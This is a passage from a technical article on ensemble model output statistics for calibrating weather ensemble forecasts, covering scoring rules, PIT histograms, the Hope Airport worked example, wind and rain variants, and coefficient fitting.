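# Ensemble model output statistics and the choice of training window

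## Ensemble forecasts, their errors, and how calibration is measured

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a regression method that turns a set of computer-simulated forecasts into one probability distribution for a single quantity, such as tomorrow's noon temperature at a particular weather station. Forecasters estimate its few coefficients by comparing past forecasts with the observations that followed, and they usually repeat the estimate every day on the most recent few weeks of data. Statisticians at the University of Washington developed the method in the early 2000s, and weather centres in several countries have since applied it. The main practical choice is how much past data to use. A short record gives noisy coefficients, while a long one may include data from a different season or an older version of the weather model. Choosing the length requires some idea of the errors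 in the raw simulations and a way to measure the quality of a probability forecast.

### What an ensemble is

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations of motion forward in time. That estimate is never exact, and small errors in it grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. The model also represents clouds and turbulence only roughly. A single run gives one value for each forecast quantity, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

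An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same event, made by running a model several times with altered starting conditions or altered versions of the model. Each run is a member. *MOS Uncertainty Estimates in an Ensemble Framework* (Glahn, Peroutka and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea to two papers. In 1969 Edward Epstein proposed equations for predicting how uncertainty changes over time, but these still require too much computation for complex models. In 1974 Cecil Leith suggested estimating the uncertainty from a sample of ordinary model runs instead. Large ensembles went into routine use in the early 1990s. The one at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has 50 members.

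The first evidence for EMOS came from a much smaller ensemble, a five-member system that the University of Washington ran for the Pacific Northwest of North America on 102 days between January and June 2000. The system used one regional model, with starting conditions from several weather centres. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method using the system's 48-hour forecasts of sea level pressure and surface temperature.

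Counting the members of a five-member ensemble can only give a frost probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and it gives zero probability to any temperature outside the members' range. Fifty members make the steps finer but don't remove the problem. Fitting a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the members, fills the gaps. That would be enough if the members behaved like random draws from the same distribution as the real weather, but generally they do not.

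### Bias and underdispersion

The first common fault is bias, an error that keeps the same sign over many forecasts. A model whose grid flattens a mountain range may place a valley station hundreds of metres too high and forecast temperatures there that are too low day after day.

The other error is underdispersion: the members lie too close together, so observations fall outside their range too often. If the observation and five members were six draws from one distribution, the observation would be equally likely to land in each of six places: below the lowest member, in any of the four gaps between neighbouring members, or above the highest. The ensemble's range covers the four gaps, so it should contain the observation two-thirds of the time. In the tests by Gneiting and colleagues, on 39 days from late April to the end of June 2000, it contained 53.9% of the pressure observations and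 only 28.7% of the temperature observations. Glahn and colleagues find such results unsurprising, since many ensembles vary the starting conditions but allow inadequately, or not at all, for errors in the model itself.

Removing the bias does not make an ensemble's range wide enough, and it can make the range narrower. When the Washington group corrected each member separately against recent observations, every member became more accurate, but the members moved closer together. The share of observations inside the range fell from 53.9% to 40.7% for pressure and rose only to 31.1% for temperature.

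### The spread-skill relationship

Even a badly scaled ensemble can carry useful information about uncertainty, because the error of the ensemble mean tends to be larger when the members are more spread out. Meteorologists call this the spread-skill relationship. For the Pacific Northwest pressure forecasts of January to June 2000, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region.

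Those figures look weak, but a perfect ensemble would not score very high either. The American Meteorological Society's *Spread skill correlation* entry in its glossary gives the reason: spread estimates the expected size of the error, and the error on any one day is a matter of luck around that expectation. A short calculation puts numbers on this. Suppose that each day's error is a draw from a normal distribution whose variance is exactly the ensemble variance, and let v be the day-to-day standard deviation of that variance divided by its average. The correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error is then

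√( v² / (3v² + 2) ).

The correlation is 0.30 when v = 0.5 and 0.45 when v = 1, and it never exceeds 0.58, however much the spread varies. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, also concluded that the correlation should be larger where spread varies more from day to day, and that spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small. Averaging over a region cancels some of the chance variation at single stations, which probably explains much of the gap between 0.33 and 0.52.

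The correlation also does not measure underdispersion, because halving the spread on every day leaves it unchanged. An ensemble can therefore be far too narrow and still correctly rank days by how hard they are to forecast. A regression can use this ranking while correcting the spread.

### Calibration, sharpness and the PIT histogram

Such a repair produces a predictive distribution, the probability distribution that the forecaster issues for a quantity. EMOS produces marginal distributions, each describing one quantity on its own, at one place and one lead time (the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it refers to). Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, point out that five weather variables on a 500 by 500 grid, with ten vertical levels and 72 lead times, already make 900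 million quantities. Correcting each one separately can lose the links between them, such as the tendency of Berlin and Hamburg to be warm together, and forecasters who need those links must restore them in a further step.

Calibration, or reliability, is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when the forecast probability of frost is 30%, frost should occur about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, and its usual measure is the average width of prediction intervals. Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a stated interval, so a 90% interval should have a coverage near 90%.

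For a fuller check, forecasters take the probability that each predictive distribution placed below the value that was later observed. This number, the probability integral transform or PIT, lies between 0 and 1. For one EMOS pressure forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia it was 0.28: the forecast had given a 28% chance to a pressure lower than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, an observation is as likely to land in the lowest tenth of its distribution as in any other tenth, and a histogram of many PIT values is flat. Departures from flatness have characteristic shapes:

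- A U shape, with too many values near 0 and 1, usually means that the distributions are too narrow. This is the mark of underdispersion.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide, so that observations seldom reach the tails.
- A slope means bias. If the bars climb to the right, observations keep landing in the upper part of the distributions and the forecasts run too low; if they fall to the right, the forecasts run too high.

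The same histogram also shows coverage. With twenty bars, the ten central bars together give the share of observations inside the central 50% interval. For a raw ensemble, the equivalent plot counts how often the observation falls in each slot between the sorted members.

A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for a good forecaster. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) demonstrated this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* with 10,000 simulated forecasts. For each one, they drew μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that second distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. A third forecaster,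 taken from an example by Thomas Hamill, knows μ but makes one of three errors at random: shifting the distribution up by half a unit, shifting it down by half a unit, or using a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The PIT histograms of all three are practically flat, because in Hamill's case the excess width on some occasions offsets the effect of the shifts on the others.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
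|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

Coverage does not separate the three either. Width does, and so do the two scores in the last columns, where lower is better.

### Two scores, and why honesty pays

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predictive distribution with the single value that occurred. Write F(t) for the forecast probability that the quantity is at most t, and y for the observation. Then

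CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(t) − 1{t ≥ y} )² dt,

where the integral runs over all values t, and 1{t ≥ y} is 1 when t is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each threshold t, the integrand is the squared difference between the forecast probability of staying at or below t and what happened, yes or no. The CRPS adds up these squared errors over every possible threshold. It comes in the units of the forecast quantity, degrees for temperature, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value it reduces to the absolute error.

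The logarithmic score uses only the forecast density f at the observed value:

LogS(f, y) = −log f(y).

Meteorologists also call the logarithmic score the ignorance score. It can be negative because a density can exceed 1, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster who believes in a distribution G minimises the expected penalty only by issuing G. (The CRPS needs the modest condition that the distributions have a finite mean.) Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, develop the general theory, with the sign reversed so that scores are rewards. For the CRPS, suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of staying below a given threshold is q but announces p. The expected squared error is then (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first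 is zero only when p = q. The same holds at every threshold, and hence for the integral. For the logarithmic score, announcing a density f while believing g increases the expected penalty by the integral of g log(g/f), which is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise.

Coverage alone offers no such protection, because a forecaster can reach 90% coverage by issuing an extremely wide interval nine days out of ten and a tiny one on the tenth.

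The logarithmic score penalizes observations far out in the tails much more heavily than the CRPS does. Suppose two normal temperature forecasts have the same mean but standard deviations of 3 degrees and half a degree, and the observation falls 3 degrees from the mean. The CRPS is about 1.8 for the wide forecast and 2.7 for the narrow one, while the logarithmic scores are 2.5 and 18.2. For a normal distribution, the logarithmic score contains the term (y − μ)²/(2σ²), where y is the observation, μ the forecast mean and σ the standard deviation, so the penalty grows with the square of the error measured in standard deviations. For large errors, the CRPS grows only linearly.

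Real forecasts show the same contrast. For the Pacific Northwest temperatures, with a normal curve fitted to the raw members, Gneiting and colleagues report a CRPS of 2.07 for the raw ensemble and 1.61 for EMOS. The logarithmic scores, 21.45 and 2.49, show how overconfident the raw ensemble was, but a few extreme cases or faulty readings can dominate an average logarithmic score, so they prefer the CRPS. Someone for whom a confident miss is a disaster might reasonably prefer the logarithmic score.

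### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery propose that probabilistic forecasts maximise the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because sharp forecasts that are not calibrated are overconfident, but it is easy to achieve without sharpness. In the pressure test, forecasts based only on the recent average and its usual variation achieved 67.0% coverage for a nominal two-thirds interval, but their intervals averaged 11.8 millibars wide. EMOS achieved 65.9% coverage with intervals averaging 4.7 millibars.

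Calibrating an underdispersive ensemble does not always widen it. At Hope Airport the five members ranged over 13.1 millibars, but the two-thirds interval from EMOS was 4.6 millibars wide. The EMOS interval was shorter than the ensemble range in 28% of the pressure forecasts.

Proponents of the principle conjecture that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the ideal one, but they also construct pairs of forecasts that satisfy the PIT criterion exactly and are narrower on average than the true distributions. A flat histogram and narrow intervals are therefore good evidence of forecast quality, but a proper score is also needed.

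### From a fixed error variance to one that follows the ensemble

Statistical correction of weather models is older than ensembles. Glahn's first-hand history, *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (2020), describes the approach William Klein championed at the US Weather Bureau from the late 1940s. Klein related local weather to observed maps of the upper air and applied the relation to forecast maps, without accounting for errors in the forecasts. In a 1948 study of winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley, this method gave the right category about two-thirds of the time with observed maps and about a quarter of the time with forecast maps.

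In 1972 Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry published model output statistics (MOS), a method that uses regression to relate observed weather directly to the numerical model's forecasts, and so corrects for the model's systematic errors. In January of that year a MOS forecast of the probability of precipitation replaced the forecasters' own product for the whole conterminous United States, according to Dallavalle (2020). MOS needs a long archive from an unchanging model, and in the mid-1960s the models were changing too fast to provide one. NOAA's *What is MOS?* still lists the need for a long sample, and for a new one whenever the model changes, among the limitations.

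In its simplest form, MOS is a linear regression, y = a + bx + error, where x is the model's forecast. It also gives a predictive distribution, which is normal with mean a + bx and variance equal to the regression's mean squared error on past data. A fuller formula for the variance adds terms for the uncertainty in a and b, which shrink as the sample grows. Neither formula accounts for how much the members of today's ensemble disagree, so the distribution has nearly the same width on a settled day as on a day when a storm's track is uncertain.

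In the late 1990s researchers combined the members of several models by regression, which improved the central forecast but did not adjust the width of the forecast distribution. In 2004 Stephen Jewson and colleagues fitted European Centre temperature forecasts with a distribution whose width depended on the ensemble spread, but they did not report tests on new data. Gneiting and colleagues, who submitted their paper the same year, made the error variance a linear function of the ensemble variance, c + dS², and tested the forecasts on days outside the training data. If spread is unrelated to error in the training data, the estimate of d falls to nearly zero and the variance becomes almost constant, as in ordinary MOS.

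## From an ensemble to a single predictive distribution

The variance c + dS² is one half of the EMOS model, and a regression equation for the mean is the other. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be the members' forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's noon temperature at one station, and let S² be the variance of those m values. The predictive distribution is then the normal distribution

N( a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ , c + dS² ).

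The first entry is the mean and the second is the variance. The members' values change with every forecast. Forecasters estimate the coefficients a, b₁, …, bₘ, c and d from past forecasts and observations, and they keep c and d from falling below zero because a variance cannot be negative.

EMOS always produces a single bell curve. Bayesian model averaging, a related method, puts a small curve around each member's corrected forecast and takes a weighted average of the curves. The resulting distribution can have two peaks when the members split into two groups, which EMOS cannot represent. Gneiting and colleagues did not consider this a serious limitation for a five-member ensemble, but larger ensembles sometimes suggest several peaks. According to Schefzik and colleagues, the two methods perform about equally well in practice, and EMOS has fewer coefficients.

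### What each coefficient corrects

The intercept a removes a constant bias. If the members are two degrees too cold on average and the weights sum to 1, a will be close to 2.

The weights b₁ to bₘ set each member's share in the mean. An accurate member tends to get a large weight, but the weight also depends on how similar its errors are to those of other members. Gneiting and colleagues imagine three unbiased models, A, B and C, in descending order of accuracy. If A and B make nearly the same errors while C's errors are independent of theirs, C can be more useful than B, because B adds little to A. When the weights sum to less than 1, the mean moves less than the members do, which is right for an ensemble whose warm forecasts are usually too warm and whose cold forecasts are usually too cold.

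The coefficients c and d set the width of the predictive distribution. When all members agree, the variance equals c. They can agree and still be wrong, because members that share a weather model also share its faults. A weather model also forecasts averages over a grid box, whereas a thermometer measures one spot. The coefficient d converts the members' disagreement into forecast variance. A large d means that errors have tended to grow with the spread.

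As an invented example, suppose that a = 0.8, c = 1.5 and d = 0.7, with temperatures in degrees Celsius, and that the weights are equal and sum to 0.95. The members average 2 °C on two days, so the predictive mean is 0.8 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.7 °C on both. On a settled day the members' standard deviation is 1 °C, the predictive variance is 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, and the probability of frost is 3%. On an unsettled day their standard deviation is 2 °C, the predictive variance is 1.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3, and the probability of frost is 10%.

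With d = 0 the two days would have the same frost probability. The model is then an ordinary multiple regression with constant error variance, that is, MOS with several forecasts as predictors. At the opposite extreme, where a = c = 0, d = 1 and every weight equals 1/m, the distribution is a normal curve with the raw ensemble's uncorrected mean and variance. Meteorologists call this standard ensemble smoothing, and it produced the CRPS of 2.07 for the raw temperature ensemble in the Pacific Northwest test. Coefficients estimated from past data can fall at either extreme or anywhere in between.

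### One weight for interchangeable members

Separate weights make sense only if the third member is the same sort of forecast every day. That was true of the Washington ensemble, where each member started from a different estimate of the atmosphere's current state, although one US centre produced three of the five estimates. The 50 members at the European Centre differ by random perturbations, so today's member 17 has nothing in particular in common with yesterday's. Statisticians call such members exchangeable. They must all have the same weight, and the model reduces to

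N( a + bX̄ , c + dS² ),

where X̄ is the ensemble mean. Four coefficients now replace the 53 that separate weights would require.

Some ensembles lie between the two cases. The Hungarian weather service has run one with ten perturbed members and one unperturbed control run. In *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, Baran and Lerch (2015) gave the ten perturbed members one shared weight and the control another. Using only the ensemble mean makes forecasts worse when members differ, and Gneiting and colleagues found that it worsened the scores by up to 7% for the Washington pressure and temperature forecasts.

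Publications also differ on whether to divide by m or by m − 1 when computing S². The choice does not matter as long as a forecaster uses it consistently, because the estimate of d adjusts for the constant factor. With five members, dividing by four instead of five makes S² 25% larger and the estimate of d 20% smaller.

An earlier version of the ensemble-mean form came from the private sector. In *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*, Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann proposed a simple method for companies that trade weather derivatives, contracts whose payout depends on quantities such as temperature. Their model has mean α + βm and standard deviation γ + δs, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble. The standard deviation is thus linear in the spread, whereas Gneiting and colleagues made the variance linear in the squared spread. The two versions differ most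 when the members nearly agree. In the variance version, a small spread hardly affects the width because c dominates, while in the other version the width grows linearly with the spread even when the spread is small. Both remain in use. Chen, Janke and colleagues (2024) chose the standard-deviation version for their EMOS benchmark in *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*.

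Jewson and colleagues fitted their model to European Centre forecasts for London's Heathrow airport, with target days throughout 2002. The correction multiplied the average spread by about 4 at the shortest lead time, by about 2 a day later, and by about 1.2 at longer lead times. It also reduced the day-to-day variation of the spread from between 20% and 55% of the average spread, depending on lead time, to between 5% and 20%, which they thought small enough for some users to ignore. One station and one year are too little to settle the matter, but the result suggests that for temperature, correcting the average spread matters more than the spread's day-to-day variation.

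### The Hope Airport forecast

The published example of an EMOS forecast is for sea level pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia. The models started at 0000 UTC on 25 May 2000 and forecast the pressure 48 hours later. Gneiting and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the 40 most recent days with forecasts and observations, and obtained a = 135.61, c = 5.74 and d = 0.00, with these weights:

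| Member | Source of starting conditions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AVN | US National Centers for Environmental Prediction | 0.38 |
| GEM | Canadian Meteorological Centre | 0.36 |
| ETA | US National Centers for Environmental Prediction | −0.16 |
| NGM | US National Centers for Environmental Prediction | 0.01 |
| NOGAPS | US Navy | 0.29 |

The three members with a common source were highly correlated over the training period (0.93 to 0.97). AVN, the most accurate of the three, received most of the group's weight, and the negative weight on ETA is a side effect of these correlations.

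The intercept of 135.61 is large because the weights sum to only 0.88, not because the models were 135 millibars out. For pressures around 1,010 millibars, the weighted members alone would give a value more than 100 millibars too low. The predictive mean cannot be calculated exactly from the table, because a rounding error of 0.005 in a single weight moves it by 5 millibars. The midpoint of the published central 66⅔% interval, which ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, gives a more precise value of 1009.6.

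Because d = 0, the variance equals c, which is 5.74, whatever the ensemble members forecast. The standard deviation is therefore √5.74, or about 2.40 millibars. The central 66⅔% of a normal distribution lies within 0.967 standard deviations of the mean, which is 2.3 millibars on each side here. The resulting interval, 1009.6 ± 2.3 millibars, matches the published one.

The range of the five raw forecasts, nominally also a 66⅔% interval, ran from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars and was nearly three times as wide as the EMOS interval. A normal curve fitted to the raw forecasts would also have given a much wider interval than EMOS. Because the forecasts span 13.1 millibars, their standard deviation is at least 4.1 wherever the middle three lie, so the fitted curve's 66⅔% interval would have been at least 8.0 millibars wide. The two highest forecasts came from ETA and NGM, which had weights of −0.16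 and 0.01, so the upper end of the raw range had almost no influence on the EMOS mean.

The PIT value of 0.28 corresponds to an observed pressure near 1008.2 millibars, inside both intervals. This single case does not show that narrowing the interval was right, and the narrowing depended on the estimate d = 0, which came from a training period in which spread and error were almost unrelated. The 65.9% coverage over the whole pressure test is better evidence, since the test included the 28% of forecasts whose EMOS interval was shorter than the raw range.

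The formula shows when EMOS narrows a forecast. The predictive variance is smaller than the ensemble variance when c + dS² < S², and for d below 1 this means

S² > c / (1 − d).

With the coefficients of 25 May, the threshold is a spread of 2.40 millibars. EMOS widens a normal curve fitted to the raw members at stations where their spread is below this threshold and narrows it where the spread is above, which pulls very small and very large spreads towards a middle value. Most spreads in an underdispersive ensemble are small, so EMOS usually widens the curve. In the Washington tests, the average width of the 66⅔% interval rose from 3.93 to 4.71 millibars for pressure and from 2.55 to 5.43 degrees for temperature.

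### Wind speed: cutting off the impossible values

A normal distribution always gives some probability to negative values. This probability is negligible for pressure, but a normal forecast for wind speed with a mean and standard deviation of 2 metres per second gives a 16% probability to negative speeds. Observed wind speeds are also skewed, with many light winds and a few strong ones.

The usual remedy, which Thordis Thorarinsdottir and Tilmann Gneiting introduced in 2010, is a normal distribution truncated at zero. The forecaster deletes the part below zero and scales up the rest until the total probability is 1 again. The density at a speed x ≥ 0 is

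(1/σ) φ((x − μ)/σ) / Φ(μ/σ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The equations for μ and σ² have the same form as the mean and variance in the Gaussian model, but μ is no longer the mean. With μ = 2 and σ = 2, the forecaster divides the density by 0.84, and the mean of the distribution becomes about 2.6 metres per second.

This model now also corrects AI weather forecasts. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, applied it to two European Centre ensembles, one physics-based and one AI. They used forecasts up to 15 days ahead for 9,246 stations around the world between July and November 2025. They wrote the equations as μ = a + b²X̄ and σ² = c² + d²S², squaring the coefficients to rule out negative multipliers. The raw physics-based ensemble was substantially better than the raw AI ensemble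 at every lead time. EMOS significantly improved both and narrowed the gap. The physics-based forecasts' remaining advantage was mostly significant only at short lead times.

The upper tail of a truncated normal distribution is thin, so it tends to give too little probability to gales. Two alternatives have heavier tails. The log-normal model uses the same kind of equations for its mean M and variance V, and converts them into the two parameters of the log-normal distribution by

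μ = log( M² / √(V + M²) ) and σ² = log( 1 + V/M² ).

The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution comes from the statistics of maxima and has a third parameter that controls how heavy its tail is. It gives some probability to negative wind speeds, so *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* cuts the distribution off at zero.

Forecasters can also combine thin-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013), in *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, used the truncated normal distribution when the ensemble median was low and the GEV when it was high. For daily maximum winds in Germany, this switching method had the highest skill in the upper tail, although the truncated normal and the GEV alone were also calibrated and sharp. Switching requires a threshold for the median, and a fixed threshold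 cannot adapt when the ensemble changes. Baran and Lerch therefore mixed a truncated normal and a log-normal density and estimated the mixing weight together with the other coefficients. In three ensembles, the mixture did significantly better than either distribution alone.

Chen and colleagues judge the differences between wind speed distributions to be usually minor. The choice of tail still matters on the few days when someone has to decide on a storm warning, but average scores depend mostly on ordinary winds, which all these distributions describe well enough. More flexible distributions also have more coefficients, and a short record may not contain enough data to estimate them well.

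### Rain: a probability for exactly zero

Rainfall is harder to model because the amount is exactly zero on many days, and a smooth density cannot give a single value a positive probability. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, says a suitable distribution must have no negative amounts, a positive probability of zero, and a long tail to the right. Censoring at zero meets the first two requirements by taking a distribution that extends below zero and moving all the probability there onto zero. Truncation instead redistributes that probability among the positive values. If 16% of the original distribution lies below zero, the probability of a dry day is 16% with censoring and zero with truncation.

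The censored and shifted gamma model of Baran and Nemoda (2015), in *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model*, starts from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers. Written with the same letters as the Gaussian model, its mean and variance are

μ = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ and σ² = c + dX̄.

These determine the shape k = μ²/σ² and the scale θ = σ²/μ of the gamma distribution. Let G be its cumulative distribution function. The model shifts the distribution to the left by an amount δ > 0 and censors it at zero, so that for every amount x ≥ 0

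P(rain ≤ x) = G(x + δ).

Setting x = 0 gives the probability of no rain, G(δ).

As another example with invented coefficients, let a = 0.5, c = 0.25, d = 3.15 and δ = 1, with amounts in millimetres, and let the weights be equal and sum to 0.7. If every member is dry, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, so k = 1 and θ = 0.5. A gamma distribution with k = 1 is exponential, so the probability of a dry day is G(δ) = 1 − exp(−δ/θ) = 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. The remaining 14% allows for showers that all the members missed. If the members average 5 millimetres, μ = 4 and σ² = 16, so k is again 1 and θ = 4. The probability of a dry day falls to 22%, and the probability of more than 10 millimetres is exp(−11/4), or 6%.

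In this model the variance depends on the ensemble mean, because heavy rain is harder to forecast than light rain, and not on the ensemble variance. Baran and Nemoda also tried the ensemble variance and the average difference between pairs of members as predictors of σ². Both did significantly worse on the two ensembles they tested, an eight-member ensemble from Washington and the Hungarian one.

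Scheuerer censored a GEV distribution instead. Its location depends on the ensemble mean and the share of members that forecast no rain. Its scale depends on the average difference between pairs of members, which reacts less to one extreme member than the variance does. The gamma model performed slightly better in Baran and Nemoda's tests, but Scheuerer's model remains in use. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses it for rain, alongside the four-coefficient normal model.

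The probability at zero complicates the PIT histogram because every dry day with the same forecast would produce the same PIT value, so the histogram would have spikes even if the forecasts were perfect. Baran and Nemoda therefore drew a random number between zero and the forecast probability of no rain for each dry day, which makes the histogram flat when the forecasts are calibrated.

### What a user takes from the distribution

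A forecaster can use a predictive distribution to answer any probability question about a single quantity. The probability of an event is the area under the density curve over the values that make up the event. At Hope Airport, with a mean of 1009.6 and a standard deviation of 2.40 millibars, the probability of a pressure below 1005 was about 3%, although one of the five raw forecasts lay below that value. The central 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which here is 1005.7 to 1013.5 millibars.

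Users who want a single number can choose the median, which minimises the expected absolute error, or the mean, which minimises the expected squared error. The two are equal for a normal distribution but can be far apart for rain. In the invented example with a 22% chance of a dry day, the median is 1.8 millimetres and the mean is 3.1. Some users need the full distribution. Jewson and colleagues point out that pricing a weather option requires it, while pricing a simple weather swap takes only the expected temperature.

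Other users, such as hydrologists who run a river model once per member, need a set of possible values. Random draws from the distribution would work, but Gneiting and colleagues prefer quantiles at the equally spaced levels 1/(m + 1), 2/(m + 1), …, m/(m + 1). Five quantiles for Hope Airport are 1007.3, 1008.6, 1009.6, 1010.6 and 1011.9 millibars. They span exactly the 66⅔% interval, and the observation is equally likely to fall into each of the six slots around them, as with a calibrated raw ensemble. Schefzik and colleagues describe a different set of levels, ½/m, 1½/m and so on, as optimal for the expected CRPS. With five members, the lowest and highest of these levels would be 10% and 90%. Each outer slot would then contain a tenth of the observations and each inner slot a fifth, so the rank histogram would have a hump. A user can ask for any number of quantiles, whatever the size of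 the original ensemble.

### From separate quantities to a joint forecast

Separate quantiles for Berlin and Hamburg do not show which values belong together. Ensemble copula coupling, described by Schefzik and colleagues, takes this information from the raw ensemble. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the quantities depend on one another, separately from their marginal distributions. The forecaster computes as many quantiles for each place, variable and lead time as there are raw members, then assigns them to members by their raw ranks. If member 7 was the third-warmest in Berlin and the warmest in Hamburg, the new member 7 receives the third-highest Berlin quantile and the highest Hamburg quantile. With marginals from Bayesian model averaging, this reordering lowered the energy score, a multivariate version of the CRPS, from 1.473 to 1.428 for two-day pressure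 forecasts at Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg together. For temperature at these cities, where the forecast errors were almost uncorrelated, the score hardly changed. The method depends on the raw ranks, and Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, warns that their quality may strongly affect the result. It also cannot repair the marginals, because reordering changes only which member holds each value. If the EMOS distribution for Hamburg is too narrow, all the Hamburg values in the joint forecast are too close together, and the error affects any probability that involves Hamburg.

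## Fitting the coefficients to past forecasts

Forecasters estimate a, b₁ to bₘ, c and d from training cases, each of which pairs a past forecast with the observation that followed. For any trial set of coefficients, they can compute the distribution that EMOS would have issued in each case, score it against the observation and average the scores. They choose the coefficients with the lowest average score. Ordinary regression does the same with squared error as the score, but squared error depends only on the mean, so it leaves c and d undetermined. The CRPS and the logarithmic score depend on the whole distribution, so minimizing either one can fit the mean and the variance together.

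Gneiting and Raftery call this approach optimum score estimation. If the model has the right form, the estimates approach the true coefficients as training cases accumulate, because both scores are strictly proper. When the record is short or the form is wrong, the two scores can give different coefficients.

### The CRPS of a normal distribution

The integral that defines the CRPS has an exact solution when the predictive distribution is normal. Let μ be its mean, σ its standard deviation, and z = (y − μ)/σ the forecast error measured in standard deviations. Gneiting and colleagues integrated by parts and obtained

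CRPS = σ { z [2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π },

where Φ and φ are again the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution.

The Hope Airport forecast had a mean of 1009.6 millibars, a standard deviation of 2.40 and a PIT value of 0.28. For a normal forecast the PIT value is Φ(z), so z is −0.583 and the observation lay 1.40 millibars below the mean. The terms in the braces are then

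- z [2Φ(z) − 1] = −0.583 × (0.56 − 1) = 0.256
- 2φ(z) = 2 × 0.337 = 0.673
- 1/√π = 0.564

Subtracting the third term from the sum of the first two gives 0.365, and multiplying by 2.40 gives a CRPS of 0.88 millibars. A single-value forecast of 1009.6 would have scored its absolute error, 1.40 millibars. An observation at the mean would still have given a CRPS of 0.56 millibars, because the forecast also assigned probability to other values.

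A calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an average CRPS of σ/√π. In the Washington pressure test, the average standard deviation was 2.44 millibars, so perfect calibration would give an average CRPS of 1.38. The actual average was 1.39.

To fit the coefficients, the forecaster writes the score of each training case as a function of them and averages over all k cases:

(1/k) Σ σᵢ { Zᵢ [2Φ(Zᵢ) − 1] + 2φ(Zᵢ) − 1/√π },

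with σᵢ = √(c + dSᵢ²) and Zᵢ = (Yᵢ − a − b₁Xᵢ₁ − … − bₘXᵢₘ)/σᵢ. Here Yᵢ is the observation in case i, Xᵢ₁ to Xᵢₘ are the members' forecasts and Sᵢ² is their variance. Minimising this average is called minimum CRPS estimation.

The exact formula saves a great deal of computing. The mixture of truncated normal and log-normal distributions that Baran and Lerch proposed for wind speed has no such formula, so fitting it requires numerical integration for every training case at every step of the search. This took so long that Baran and Lerch also tried maximum likelihood.

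### Maximum likelihood and the weight of outliers

Maximum likelihood is the older and more general method. It selects the coefficients under which the training observations would have been most probable. For the normal model this means minimising

(1/k) Σ { ½ log(2πσᵢ²) + (Yᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) },

where μᵢ is the predictive mean in case i. The expression is the average logarithmic score over the training cases. If d is fixed at zero, the solution is ordinary least squares, with c equal to the mean squared residual.

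A very bad forecast affects a maximum likelihood fit more than a CRPS fit. With the mean held fixed, the score of one training case changes with σ at a rate of 2φ(z) − 1/√π for the CRPS and (1 − z²)/σ for the logarithmic score. A positive rate means that a narrower distribution would have scored better in that case, and a negative rate means that a wider one would have. The rates are 0.234 and 1/σ for an observation at the mean (z = 0), and −0.564 and −15/σ for one four standard deviations away (z = 4). One such outlier therefore offsets 15 observations at the mean in a likelihood fit, but only about 2.4 in a CRPS fit. The fitted variance applies to every later forecast, so a few extreme errors can also widen the distributions on ordinary days.

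Gneiting and colleagues fitted the Washington forecasts both ways, using the same 40-day training periods and test days. The prediction intervals had a nominal coverage of 66⅔%.

| Quantity | Fitted by | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (mb) | Likelihood | 1.394 | 2.327 | 68.09% | 4.92 |
| Pressure (mb) | CRPS | 1.393 | 2.326 | 65.91% | 4.71 |
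| Temperature (K) | Likelihood | 1.615 | 2.490 | 72.71% | 5.92 |
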